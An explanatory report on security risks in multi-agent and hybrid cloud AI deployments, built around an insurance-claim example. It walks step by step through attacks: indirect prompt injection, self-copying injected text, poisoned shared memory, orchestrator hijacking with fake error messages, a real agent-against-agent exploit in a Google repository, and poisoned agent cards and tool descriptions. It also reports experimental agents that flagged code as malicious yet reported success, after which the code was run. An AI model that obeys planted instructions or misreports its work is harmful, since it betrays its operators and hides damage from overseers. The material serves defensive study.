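# Security of multi-agent and hybrid cloud deployments of generative AI

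## What are multi-agent and hybrid cloud deployments, and where are their trust boundaries?

In a multi-agent deployment of generative AI, two or more AI agents pass work to one another. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools and act on the results. In a hybrid cloud deployment, connected parts of one system run both on an organisation's own servers ("on premises") and in a public cloud, on machines rented from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A deployment can be either or both. It is both when, for example, an insurer keeps its customer files in its own data centre, rents a language model from a cloud provider and has several agents pass a claim between the two.

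Both arrangements create trust boundaries, which are points where data, instructions or authority pass between parts that should not fully trust each other. Examples include a customer's upload reaching a company's software, a request from a rented machine reaching a private database, and one firm's agent sending a price to another's. Engineers have decades of practice guarding such boundaries in ordinary software, but part of that practice fails with language models because of how they process text.

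### From language model to agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. This loop depends on two layers of software. The harness translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input, and the scaffold adds particular tools, memory and services. If the model outputs a request to look up a policy number, for example, the harness runs the query and adds the answer to the text the model reads next. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats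 the harness as a natural control point because agent actions pass through it, so an operator can log or block them there.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, whether through messages, shared state, collective decisions or delegated actions. The number of models is irrelevant. Ten agents can share one model, while a planner, a critic and a verifier that all work inside one participant count as a single agent. Two assistants that edit the same calendar for different employees form a link of the kind Reid and colleagues have in mind, even if the assistants never exchange messages.

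Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that reads the request, writes a sub-task for each worker agent, collects the results and decides what to do next. Commercial coding tools work this way when they start several worker agents in parallel. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and reported that designed coordination between agents was still rare outside programming in mid-2026. Customer-facing systems usually had a router agent that handed the whole query to one specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time.

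### Injected instructions and borrowed authority

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, a user types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants it in a web page, document or tool result that the system later retrieves. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that sentence as an instruction.

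A fooled model that can only write text does limited damage, but the danger grows with what the agent is allowed to do. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to use them. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom illustrate the problem with an imagined procurement agent. For convenience, a company gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because the audit log shows these actions as the work of a trusted agent.

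The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the permissions its task needs. In a public cloud, an agent's code usually gets its permissions from an execution role, the cloud identity it runs under. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, the documentation for Amazon's agent-hosting service, describes two policies for such a role. The first lets the code fetch its program image, write logs, call models, and obtain the tokens that identify it to other services. The second allows only the hosting service, acting for the customer's own account, to take on the role. An injected instruction cannot add permissions to the role, but it can make the agent misuse any permission its tools expose. A tool that runs arbitrary code exposes all of them.

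### How organisations split a system between cloud and premises

Most large organisations already run AI in more than one place. Cisco's *Where should AI live?* reports that 96% of IT leaders run AI in a mix of cloud, on-premises and edge locations, based on a survey of 1,201 infrastructure decision makers by the research firm Omdia. Cisco sells equipment for such mixtures, and the 96% can include firms with no single system that spans two locations, so the figure is weak evidence of how common connected hybrids are. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) gives respondents' reasons: 54% named the fit between workload and location, 53% scalability, 51% the balance of cost and performance, 46% data sovereignty (the requirement that data stay under a particular country's law) and 45% faster response. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), an article on research by the data-software company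 Cloudera, shows no general retreat from the cloud. Respondents' plans for the next two years split almost evenly, with 29% mainly expecting to spend more on cloud, 25% to put hybrid arrangements first, 24% to spend more on premises and 22% to spend more at the edge.

The simplest hybrid deployment connects local data to a cloud model. The organisation stores its own records, and for each question its software searches them and sends the relevant passages to the cloud model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the organisation a strong model without needing the hardware and staff to run one, but every call sends passages from its records outside the organisation. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, mostly as proofs of concept, and that they relied heavily on outside providers,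 either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained.

An organisation can also reverse this arrangement by running the model on its own servers while the agent uses cloud tools such as web search, email or a mapping service. Organisations usually do this for confidentiality and legal reasons. Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* cites research by Omdia and Schneider Electric, a supplier of data-centre power equipment, in which 55% of enterprises chose on-premises AI for sovereignty, privacy and compliance. Prompts stay on the organisation's servers, except for whatever the agent includes in its tool requests, but the tools still return text that outsiders may have written.

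The most entangled arrangement is a managed cloud agent platform connected to internal systems, where the provider runs the agent loop. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a version in which orchestration, context management and error recovery stay on Anthropic's machines, while the tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, that the customer controls. The customer can also connect internal databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A small gateway inside the private network opens one encrypted outbound connection, so the customer's firewall doesn't have to allow inbound connections. AWS's *Private connectivity patterns for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway Targets* describes how Amazon's equivalent reaches on-premises servers over a dedicated line or a virtual private network.

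Customers use such platforms to avoid building their own harness while keeping their existing network rules and audit logs. AWS adds that in regulated industries, private links reduce how much of the system falls under compliance review. Files may stay inside the customer's perimeter, but tool results must be sent to the agent loop, which runs at the provider. The AWS gateway can also automatically turn a description of an existing internal interface into agent tools, one per operation. An order system built for predictable in-house programs can then receive requests written by a language model.

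### One insurance claim and its boundaries

Insurers already run small systems of cooperating agents. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars over food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work. Other agents check the cover, compare the claim with weather data, look for fraud, calculate the sum and monitor data security. An audit agent then summarises the result for a human employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says the process takes under five minutes from filing to final review. Nemo is not typical of the industry. The law firm DLA Piper notes that only 84 of the 957 uses of generative AI that insurers reported to EIOPA involved agents, and most of those were at an early stage. Some claims are already handled without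 a human decision, however. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

A hypothetical car insurer goes a step further than Nemo. Its intake agent and orchestrator run in a public cloud, while its records and payment agents run on its own servers, next to the customer database and payment system. All four agents use a model hosted by the cloud provider and share a claim file in cloud storage. A repair firm has its own agent. A policyholder reports a damaged door.

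1. The policyholder fills in a form and uploads photographs and a letter from the other driver, and the intake agent reads everything. This is the boundary between the public and the insurer. The insurer can check who holds the policy, but it has no say in what the files contain.
2. The intake agent sends a summary to the orchestrator. Both belong to the insurer and run in the same cloud, which makes this boundary easy to overlook. The summary nevertheless consists of material from outsiders.
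3. The orchestrator asks the records agent whether the policy covers the damage. The request crosses from rented machines into the insurer's private network, where something has to establish that it justifies opening this customer's file.
4. The records agent finds the policy and sends passages from it to the cloud model for interpretation. Personal data now crosses to the model's host.
5. The orchestrator sends a description of the damage to the repair firm's agent and receives a quote. This boundary separates two organisations, and the insurer can neither inspect nor correct the agent on the far side.
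6. The agents record their findings in the claim file. A boundary runs between whoever writes there and whoever reads it later, perhaps days later and for another purpose.
7. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to send the repair firm 1,800 euros. What crosses here is authority over money.

Another trust boundary lies beneath these, in the cloud infrastructure. The cloud provider operates the machines that run the intake agent and the orchestrator, and the execution roles of these two components determine what else in the insurer's cloud account their code can access.

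The insurer's system may also have participants the insurer doesn't know about. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. They also warn about systems whose designers expected them to interact with a human. If the policyholder has a personal agent fill in the form, the system then includes an agent the insurer doesn't control.

### Where an attacker can stand, and what an attack passes through

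Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path that begins at an adversary's position, passes through one or more interfaces between agents and ends in a failure of the whole system. They distinguish four positions, and an adversary could occupy any of them in the insurer's system.

An external adversary controls content or services outside the system; the other driver, who wrote the letter, could be one. A user-level adversary works through an authorised interface, like a policyholder with a valid policy and a doctored form. A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents. A dishonest repair firm would be one, as would a hacker who took over the firm's agent, because that agent's quotes affect what the insurer's agents do. An infrastructure adversary controls something the participants share, such as the orchestrator, the storage behind the claim file, or the monitoring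 service. Even if two attackers have both broken into the cloud account, one who can only read the claim file is a very different threat from one who can rewrite it. Yang and colleagues therefore want every threat model to state what the adversary can alter, for how long, and whose interests the system is supposed to protect.

Between the starting point and the damage lie six interfaces.

| Interface | What happens there | In the insurer's system |
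|---|---|---|
| Admission | Users, new agents, documents and outside data enter | The form and its attachments arrive; the repair firm's agent makes first contact |
| Message transfer | Information moves between admitted agents | The intake agent's summary goes to the orchestrator; the quote comes back |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later agent or a later run | The payment agent reads a note in the claim file from the week before |
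| Authority transfer and action | A message or delegated task leads to the use of a privileged tool | The records agent opens a customer's file; the payment agent sends money |
| Collective commitment | Separate outputs become one group decision | The claim counts as valid because the intake, records and repair agents' reports agree |
| Detection and intervention | Monitoring, blocking, revocation and repair take place | Staff read the message log and can freeze a payment |

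Yang and colleagues use this map to trace an attack from experiments on control-flow hijacking, in which outside content enters a system, trusted agents relay it, and it ends up steering an agent that can run code or send email. In the insurer's case, the attack starts with a letter from the other driver that contains a passage phrased as a payment instruction. The letter passes admission because claimants are supposed to send letters. The intake agent's summary repeats the passage as a fact about the claim. The orchestrator builds a payment task on it, and the payment agent receives a well-formed order from the only sender entitled to give it. Each step looks normal on its own, so the violation is visible only to someone who follows the request's origin and the authority behind it along the whole route.

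Failures of collective commitment can be harder to notice. When three agents agree that the claim is sound, their agreement may be worth little more than one piece of evidence, even though it looks like three, if they all relied on the same letter or run on the same model with the same blind spots. Yang and colleagues propose comparing runs with and without the interaction to determine whether the presence of several agents causes such failures or merely accompanies them.

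### Why a language model makes the boundaries harder to hold

Ordinary software had a similar problem in the 1990s. Websites pasted visitors' input into commands written in SQL, a database language, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's values separately. Because the database engine processes commands and values differently, it never interprets a value as a command, whatever the visitor types.

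A language model has no such separation. It receives the insurer's instructions, the driver's letter and the repair firm's quote as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the quoted material, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but in David C's view they all impose a distinction that the technology does not contain, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. On this account, a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which is a bug that someone can fix. This argument rests on how current models work and does not prove that a complete fix is impossible. Designers can also still build firm checks around the model.

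Chains of agents also make it harder to trace where information came from. When the intake agent summarises the letter, the driver's words reappear as the words of an insurer's agent. The payment agent can verify by cryptographic signature that its order came from the orchestrator. That check is not enough, because the payment agent also needs the source of the orchestrator's reasons, which a free-text summary does not preserve.

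One partial defense is to pass less text between agents. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs. In their example, a claims system, the triage agent passes on a claim number, a policy number, a date, an amount and a list of documents instead of a paragraph. A date field leaves little room for a stray instruction, but an inflated amount would still fit the required format, and the listed documents are still free-form.

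David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The repair firm has no right to order payments from the insurer's account, so the orchestrator should lose that right once it has read the firm's quote. Taken literally, the rule would stop the claim at the seventh step, because the orchestrator cannot arrange the payment without reading the quote. Something other than a language model has to check the payment, either a fixed program that compares the sum with the policy limit and the account number with a register, or a person, as at Allianz.

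## How does an attack on one agent spread to others?

In the insurer's system, only the intake agent reads the other driver's letter, but a sentence from that letter can still reach the payment agent. Researchers have demonstrated three ways an attack can spread from an exposed agent to a shielded one. The exposed agent can copy the attacker's instructions into its own messages. It can save false content in a memory that other agents read later. It can also pass on a report that changes which agent the orchestrator calls next, which is called control-flow hijacking.

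### Instructions that copy themselves

An ordinary injected instruction often stops at the first agent that reads it, because that agent sends on a summary or an answer instead of the original text. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, got around this by including an order to reproduce the whole injected text in the reply. The text also contains an order to drop the current job, a list of tasks for agents with particular tools, and a space for collecting data.

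Suppose a user asks a group of agents to summarise a web page where an attacker has planted a text containing an instruction to copy it, tasks for different agents and a space for data. The agent that reads the page outputs the planted text instead of a summary. The next agent, which manages a database, finds its task, copies customer records into the space for data and sends everything on. A third agent, which writes code, produces a program that sends the records to the attacker's server, and a tool runs it. Only the first agent opened the web page. In a scam, the last agent leaves out the copying instruction and shows the user only a malicious link, so the user has no sign that anything went wrong.

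Lee and Tiwari tested self-copying text, which orders each agent to pass it on, on lines of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages. For comparison, they planted text without the copying order, which only made the first agent pass a single instruction to the second. When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying text's success rate for scams, malware links and manipulated content was 13.92% higher with GPT-4o and roughly three times as high with GPT-3.5. For data theft with more than three agents, the simpler text did better by 8.48% on average, probably because copying gave each agent another step to get wrong.

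When agents saw only part of the message history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass it on stopped the spread. The simpler attack rarely got beyond the second agent. Restricting which of each other's messages agents can see therefore helps against both attacks, but less against the self-copying one.

These attacks failed more often against GPT-3.5 than against the stronger GPT-4o, mostly because GPT-3.5 did not carry them out correctly. Among the failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy, did nothing or produced an error. A more capable model is better at detecting the attack, but also better at carrying it out if it doesn't detect it. When Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it and used no other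 defence, the success rate fell by only 5%.

### How fast an infection grows

A few months earlier, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had shown the same kind of spread with an image. Its simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads pictures and text. Each agent kept a short chat history and an album of recently seen images. In every round, a random half of the agents each questioned one agent from the other half. The questioner picked an image from its album to send with the question, and the answerer saved the image in its own album.

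Gu and colleagues altered one image too slightly for a person to notice. They tuned the alteration until the album search returned the image for any query and the model produced a chosen harmful sentence whenever it received the image. An agent that carried the image would then keep sending it to new partners without further help from the attacker.

They describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. Let β be the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes the image to a partner without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. In any one chat, the probability that the questioner carries the image and the answerer does not is c(1 − c). There is one chat for every two agents, which is where the division by two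 comes from:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

At the start, c is close to zero, so 1 − c is close to one and the share grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. That rate is positive only if β is greater than 2γ, which is the threshold for an outbreak. Above the threshold, the share levels off at c = 1 − 2γ/β, where new infections balance recoveries. At or below it, the infection dies out.

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the threshold condition holds because β is greater than 2γ = 0.2, and the infection levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75% of the agents. Half of the agents carry the image after about 24 rounds if one in a thousand starts with it, and after about 47 rounds if one in a million does. A population a thousand times larger therefore delays the attacker by only about 23 rounds. If the operators could raise γ to 0.4, the infection would disappear in a population of any size. Gu and colleagues offer the threshold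 as a test for defences but leave open how to build a defence that passes.

In simulations with 256 agents, the share infected approached 100% by round 24. In the paper's best-known result, nearly all of a million agents were infected before round 32. Gu and colleagues started that run with the image already in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. Spread from a single agent to a million is therefore a prediction of the equation, which fits the smaller runs well, and not a simulated result.

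The equation also assumes that agents meet at random. An insurer's agents have fixed partners and fixed jobs, so the growth curve is of little use for predicting how an attack would spread among them. The attack relied on the tuned image. When Gu and colleagues tried plain written instructions instead, either as text or inside a picture, no agents became infected.

Lee and Tiwari later got a text attack to spread too, in a simulated town of GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs. The attack infected all agents in a town of 10 by turn 4.7 on average, and all in a town of 50 by about turn 11. However, they started it by overwriting the first agent's system instructions, which someone who only plants a document can't do.

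### False content in shared memory

A message usually affects only one task, whereas stored text can affect an agent weeks later. An agent reads the attacker's material and writes a note or summary to a store that other agents use. When another agent's search later returns the note, that agent treats it as part of the organisation's own records. In the insurer's case, a claim file might contain the note "repair firm's new account number confirmed by phone". The attacker doesn't need access to the system when the payment agent reads it.

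The search has to retrieve the planted text, and attackers can influence that too. In Lee and Tiwari's town, each agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest on recency, relevance and importance, and a language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. But the model had to read the attacker's text to rate it, so Lee and Tiwari added a sentence to the text with an instruction to give it the top score. The average rose to 10, and the infection spread through the whole town. Each retrieval also made the memory count as recent again, so it was more likely to be retrieved the next time.

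An infection also spreads more slowly when agents have shorter memories. When Gu and colleagues cut each agent's album from ten images to two, the share of agents showing harmful behaviour at round 16 fell from 78% to 54%, and reaching 90% took 23 rounds instead of 18. In the equation, a smaller album raises γ because the bad image drops out sooner. Even two images were enough to keep this infection going, though, and agents that remember only two documents would be of little use for processing an insurer's claims.

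Stored content can do harm without containing any instruction. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which a few false passages in a document collection made a model give the attacker's answer to a chosen question in up to 97% of attempts. A filter that looks for commands would not catch a false account number. Yang and colleagues cite an even harder case, in which individually true reports steer a group of agents towards a false belief.

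Stored text is also harder to clean up than messages. Agents turn it into summaries, plans and further notes, so deleting the driver's letter leaves every summary of the letter in place. Yang and colleagues stress that operators can repair this derived material only if they can trace it to its source.

### Hijacking the orchestrator

Neither copying nor long-term memory is necessary if the attacker can influence what the orchestrator does next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the content that agents produce from the status reports they send about their work, such as "done" or "access denied". An orchestrator uses these reports to choose the next agent. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker fakes one:

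1. A user asks the system to show what is in a file, perhaps an email attachment.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads files.
3. The file holds text that looks like an error message, claiming that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. It also holds malicious code.
4. The file-reading agent passes the apparent error on to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator looks for a way round the error and calls the agent that runs code.
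6. That agent runs the file, and the attacker gains remote control of the machine.

Every agent in this chain was still doing its job. The file reader reported what it found, the orchestrator dealt with an obstacle, and the code agent did what the orchestrator asked. Triedman and colleagues call the agents confused deputies that launder the attacker's request into a trusted report. The attack exploits the system's ability to recover from errors, which is a large part of why such systems are useful.

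The experiments covered three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models. AutoGen ran with three ways of choosing the next agent. The main test used a web page that led the system to download and run a malicious program. It paired each of three fake error messages with each of two wordings of the user's request and repeated each pairing ten times, for a total of 60 runs per combination of framework and model.

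Triedman and colleagues report success rates between 45% and 64%, averaged over models. Their figures for individual models imply higher averages for AutoGen, between 67% and 77%, and they appear to have swapped AutoGen's web-page and local-file averages. In any case, success rates vary widely across combinations of model and framework. The attack worked in every run with GPT-4o-mini on one version of AutoGen, and in 2% of runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MetaGPT.

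When a user openly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. When the instruction came through the web page, systems built on the same model carried it out in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the framework. A safety test of the model alone would not have revealed this.

Triedman and colleagues also tried three published templates for ordinary indirect prompt injection, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. They conclude that hijacking is a separate kind of attack. The mechanism is different, but three fixed templates are weak evidence that ordinary injection fails against such systems. Lee and Tiwari had earlier reported that their self-copying text made GPT-4o agents take harmful actions more than 80% of the time, although those actions were scams and data theft as well as malware.

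The logs from these experiments show that a multi-agent system can run malicious code even when one of its agents refuses to write it or recognises the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to be run. In another case, the user's request contained no bait. After describing a harmless file, the system began exploring the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

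### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Lupinacci and colleagues argued that models apply weaker safety standards to requests from other agents. Of the 17 models they tested, 7 (41.2%) ran malware when the attack came directly, 9 (52.9%) when it came in hidden text in a retrieved PDF, and 14 (82.4%) when another agent passed it on. These widely cited percentages are shares of models and don't measure how often an attempted attack succeeds.

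The paper's revised version has quite different numbers. It tests 18 models with six malicious prompts for each kind of attack, and counts a model as vulnerable if any one of them succeeds.

| How the malicious command arrived | Vulnerable models, first version | Vulnerable models, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the prompt | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| In a retrieved document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
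| From another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

With more attempts, nearly every model failed at least once, and the gap between direct and peer requests shrank from 41 percentage points to about 6. Attacks through retrieved documents now succeeded on the fewest models, whereas before they had ranked in the middle. The claim that models place special trust in other agents has to rest on how often attacks succeed, and that evidence gives it some support. The most effective prompt from a peer agent worked on every model, while the most effective one in a retrieved document worked on 78%.

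The experiment doesn't isolate trust as cleanly as Lupinacci and colleagues suggest. In the first version, the direct test asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to run it only if it seemed safe. In the peer test, the model was told that other agents would call it to complete specific operations. Only the direct test prompted the model to be suspicious, so the wording may explain part of the difference in results. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, also went against the pattern, running the malware when it came from a retrieved document but refusing when it came from a peer.

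In a follow-up test on three models, an attack's success depended more on what the last agent's tool could do than on who had sent the request. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command tool with one that could only run "ping", a program that checks whether another computer responds. Direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with a second command attached. With two agents the attack failed, because the called agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. When the researchers replaced "ping" with a file-search program that can launch other programs, the two-agent attack worked again on all three models.

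### How the connections between agents change the damage

The topology, or pattern of connections, determines how many agents an attack must pass through and which agents the others depend on. In a chain, one agent that drops the planted text can protect all the agents after it, as happened with partial message sharing in Lee and Tiwari's tests. In a star, every message goes through an orchestrator, so an attacker who fools the orchestrator can reach every worker in one more step. Random pairing has no central agent, and the infection in Gu and colleagues' simulation kept spreading by new routes.

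Running agents in a fixed order may be no safer than letting an orchestrator choose freely. Triedman and colleagues tested a version of AutoGen that called its agents in a preset rotation, and the web attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. All agents could see part of what the others had done, and the agent that ran code got its turn regardless. A fixed order that never leads from outside text to a code-running agent might be safer, but they did not test one.

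These experiments rarely change one thing at a time. A new topology usually also changes what agents remember, which tools they can reach and who monitors them. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to vary these separately where they can. They also note that the same arrangement can raise the risk with one model or protocol and lower it with another, and the ping test is a small example of this.

Most of the measured rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have replaced. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests of 14 attack routes against a six-agent system designed to resemble one in commercial use. Injection succeeded in 31.2% of cases, and in 4.2% after the researchers added four defences to the system's architecture. The 31.2% rate is lower than those in Triedman and colleagues' tests, but this does not prove that models have improved, because the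 rate combines many routes of varying strength and comes from a different system. It indicates that spread between agents remained a practical problem in 2026.

### One agent against another in a Google repository

In August 2026 the security firm Pillar Security published *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), which describes what the firm calls the first practical case of one AI agent exploiting another in a production system. The case involves the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents. The toolkit has been downloaded more than 90 million times, according to *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent") (Antipov, 2026).

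Google ran two kinds of agents there. A public agent sorted incoming bug reports and pull requests (proposed code changes). Anyone could submit these, so the agent read text from strangers. A second agent had wider permissions, and only the project's trusted members were supposed to be able to start it, by mentioning it in a comment. But the public agent posted its comments with a project member's access token, so the software guarding the second agent treated these comments as that member's.

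At first the finding seemed minor, as Lisichkin recalls in the abstract for a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON. An outsider could make a bot post comments of the outsider's choosing, which hardly sounds like a break-in. It became serious because a comment could start the privileged agent. Antipov describes how an attacker might have used this:

1. The attacker submits a pull request that contains a real fix along with malicious code. Having contributed useful changes earlier would help.
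2. The public agent reads it and marks it for review.
3. The attacker submits another pull request with an injected instruction in its text.
4. The public agent follows the instruction and posts a comment that calls the privileged agent.
5. The privileged agent starts, because the comment appears to come from a trusted member, and carries out the attacker's action.

The record would then make it look as if a person had asked for a review and Google's Gemini model had checked and approved the code, although no maintainer had done anything. The route resembles control-flow hijacking because outside text determined which agent ran next, but here a fixed rule about comments triggered that agent, with no orchestrator involved. Because the files describing these workflows were public, an attacker could have worked out the link between the agents in advance.

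The researchers showed they could steal a GitHub token that allows changes to pull requests, but they did not get malicious code into the toolkit. The repository did not merge code automatically after the bot's review, so an attacker would still have had to persuade a human maintainer to accept the change. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the machine running the workflow also held a long-lived personal access token and Google Cloud credentials, which someone might have been able to extract just by opening a bug report.

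Google confirmed the findings and removed the vulnerable set-up. It gave Pillar Security an honourable mention but paid no reward, reasoning that an attack on the toolkit's users would have depended on deceiving a maintainer. The demonstration was limited in that way, though a forged history of reviews might deceive a maintainer. Pillar Security believes most of the attack would have failed if the public agent had posted under a separate bot account.

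## How can agents know who they are dealing with?

Google controls its own repository, so it could have given the public agent a separate account there. Checking identity is harder between companies, because neither controls the other's accounts. Before the car insurer's orchestrator sends a claim to the repair firm's agent, it needs evidence that the agent belongs to that firm.

Two open standards, MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), cover most of this area. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google introduced A2A in April 2025 to let agents find one another and exchange tasks. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now governs both. MCP's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A2A involves more trust in unfamiliar agents. By design, an A2A client cannot see the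 reasoning, tools or memory of the agent it hands work to, as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues point out in *A2ABreak* (2026).

### One exchange under A2A

Both standards distinguish what an implementer must do, should do (unless there is a good reason not to) and may do. Under version 1.0 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the insurer's request for a quote goes through five steps.

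1. Discovery. The orchestrator looks for the repair agent's card, a machine-readable file describing the agent. It can try a fixed path on the firm's web domain, query a registry, or use an address that the insurer's staff entered beforehand.
2. Agent card. The card gives the agent's name, skills, network address and accepted login methods. The firm must provide a card and may sign it cryptographically. The insurer should verify a signature before trusting the card.
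3. Authentication. In production, both sides must use an encrypted connection. The orchestrator should check the firm's certificate, as a web browser does. It obtains its own login credentials outside A2A and attaches them to every request, and the repair agent must check them against the requirements in its card.
4. Task. The orchestrator sends the description and photographs. The repair agent can answer at once or open a task, which then moves through states such as "working" and "input required". On every request, the agent must check what the caller is allowed to see.
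5. Reply. The quote comes back as text, structured data or a link to a file.

These rules require the repair firm to authenticate the insurer but only recommend that the insurer authenticate the repair firm. Most web software checks certificates by default, which reduces the difference in practice. The requirement is also weaker than it looks, because specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists login methods among a card's optional fields, so an agent can declare none.

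ACP, another protocol for communication between agents, also makes strict checking optional. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reports tampering and data theft in tests with strict checking turned off.

### One tool call under MCP

Suppose the insurer's records agent reaches the customer database through an MCP server, a program that offers database queries as tools. The agent's harness contains an MCP client, which first requests the list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input format. The model reads this list, picks a tool and fills in the policy number. The client sends the call, and the server returns the policy for the model to read.

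Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. For clients, it mostly makes recommendations. They should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user what they are about to send, check results before passing them to the model and keep a log. However, they must distrust annotations, which describe a tool's behaviour, unless these come from a trusted server.

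The duty to sanitise outputs is hard to fulfil. A program can strip executable scripts from a result, but it can't reliably catch injected instructions.

Login is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a server uses the standard's login scheme, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires it to reject any access token that was not issued for that server. This stops someone from using a token meant for one service to access another.

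### Cards and tool descriptions that mislead

In both protocols, the first thing a model reads about a counterpart is text that the counterpart wrote. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes two attacks on agent cards that this makes possible and that the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the network address, so the insurer's photographs go to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples. An orchestrator comparing several repair firms would read those instructions before sending anyone a task.

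A company can also publish an authentic card that contains lies. Lotfi and colleagues observe that the skills on an agent's card are text fields that its owner fills in, and A2A has no way to verify them. A fraudulent agent could advertise expertise in damage assessment, collect claims files from insurers and return invented assessments without breaking the protocol's rules.

MCP tool descriptions create the same opening. If the insurer adds a weather service to check hail claims, the description of its forecast tool could contain an instruction to include the customer's file in each query. Reviewing the tool before installation offers limited protection because the server may change its tool list later. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) argues that risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. Here, the weather tool is dangerous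 because the same agent can read customer files.

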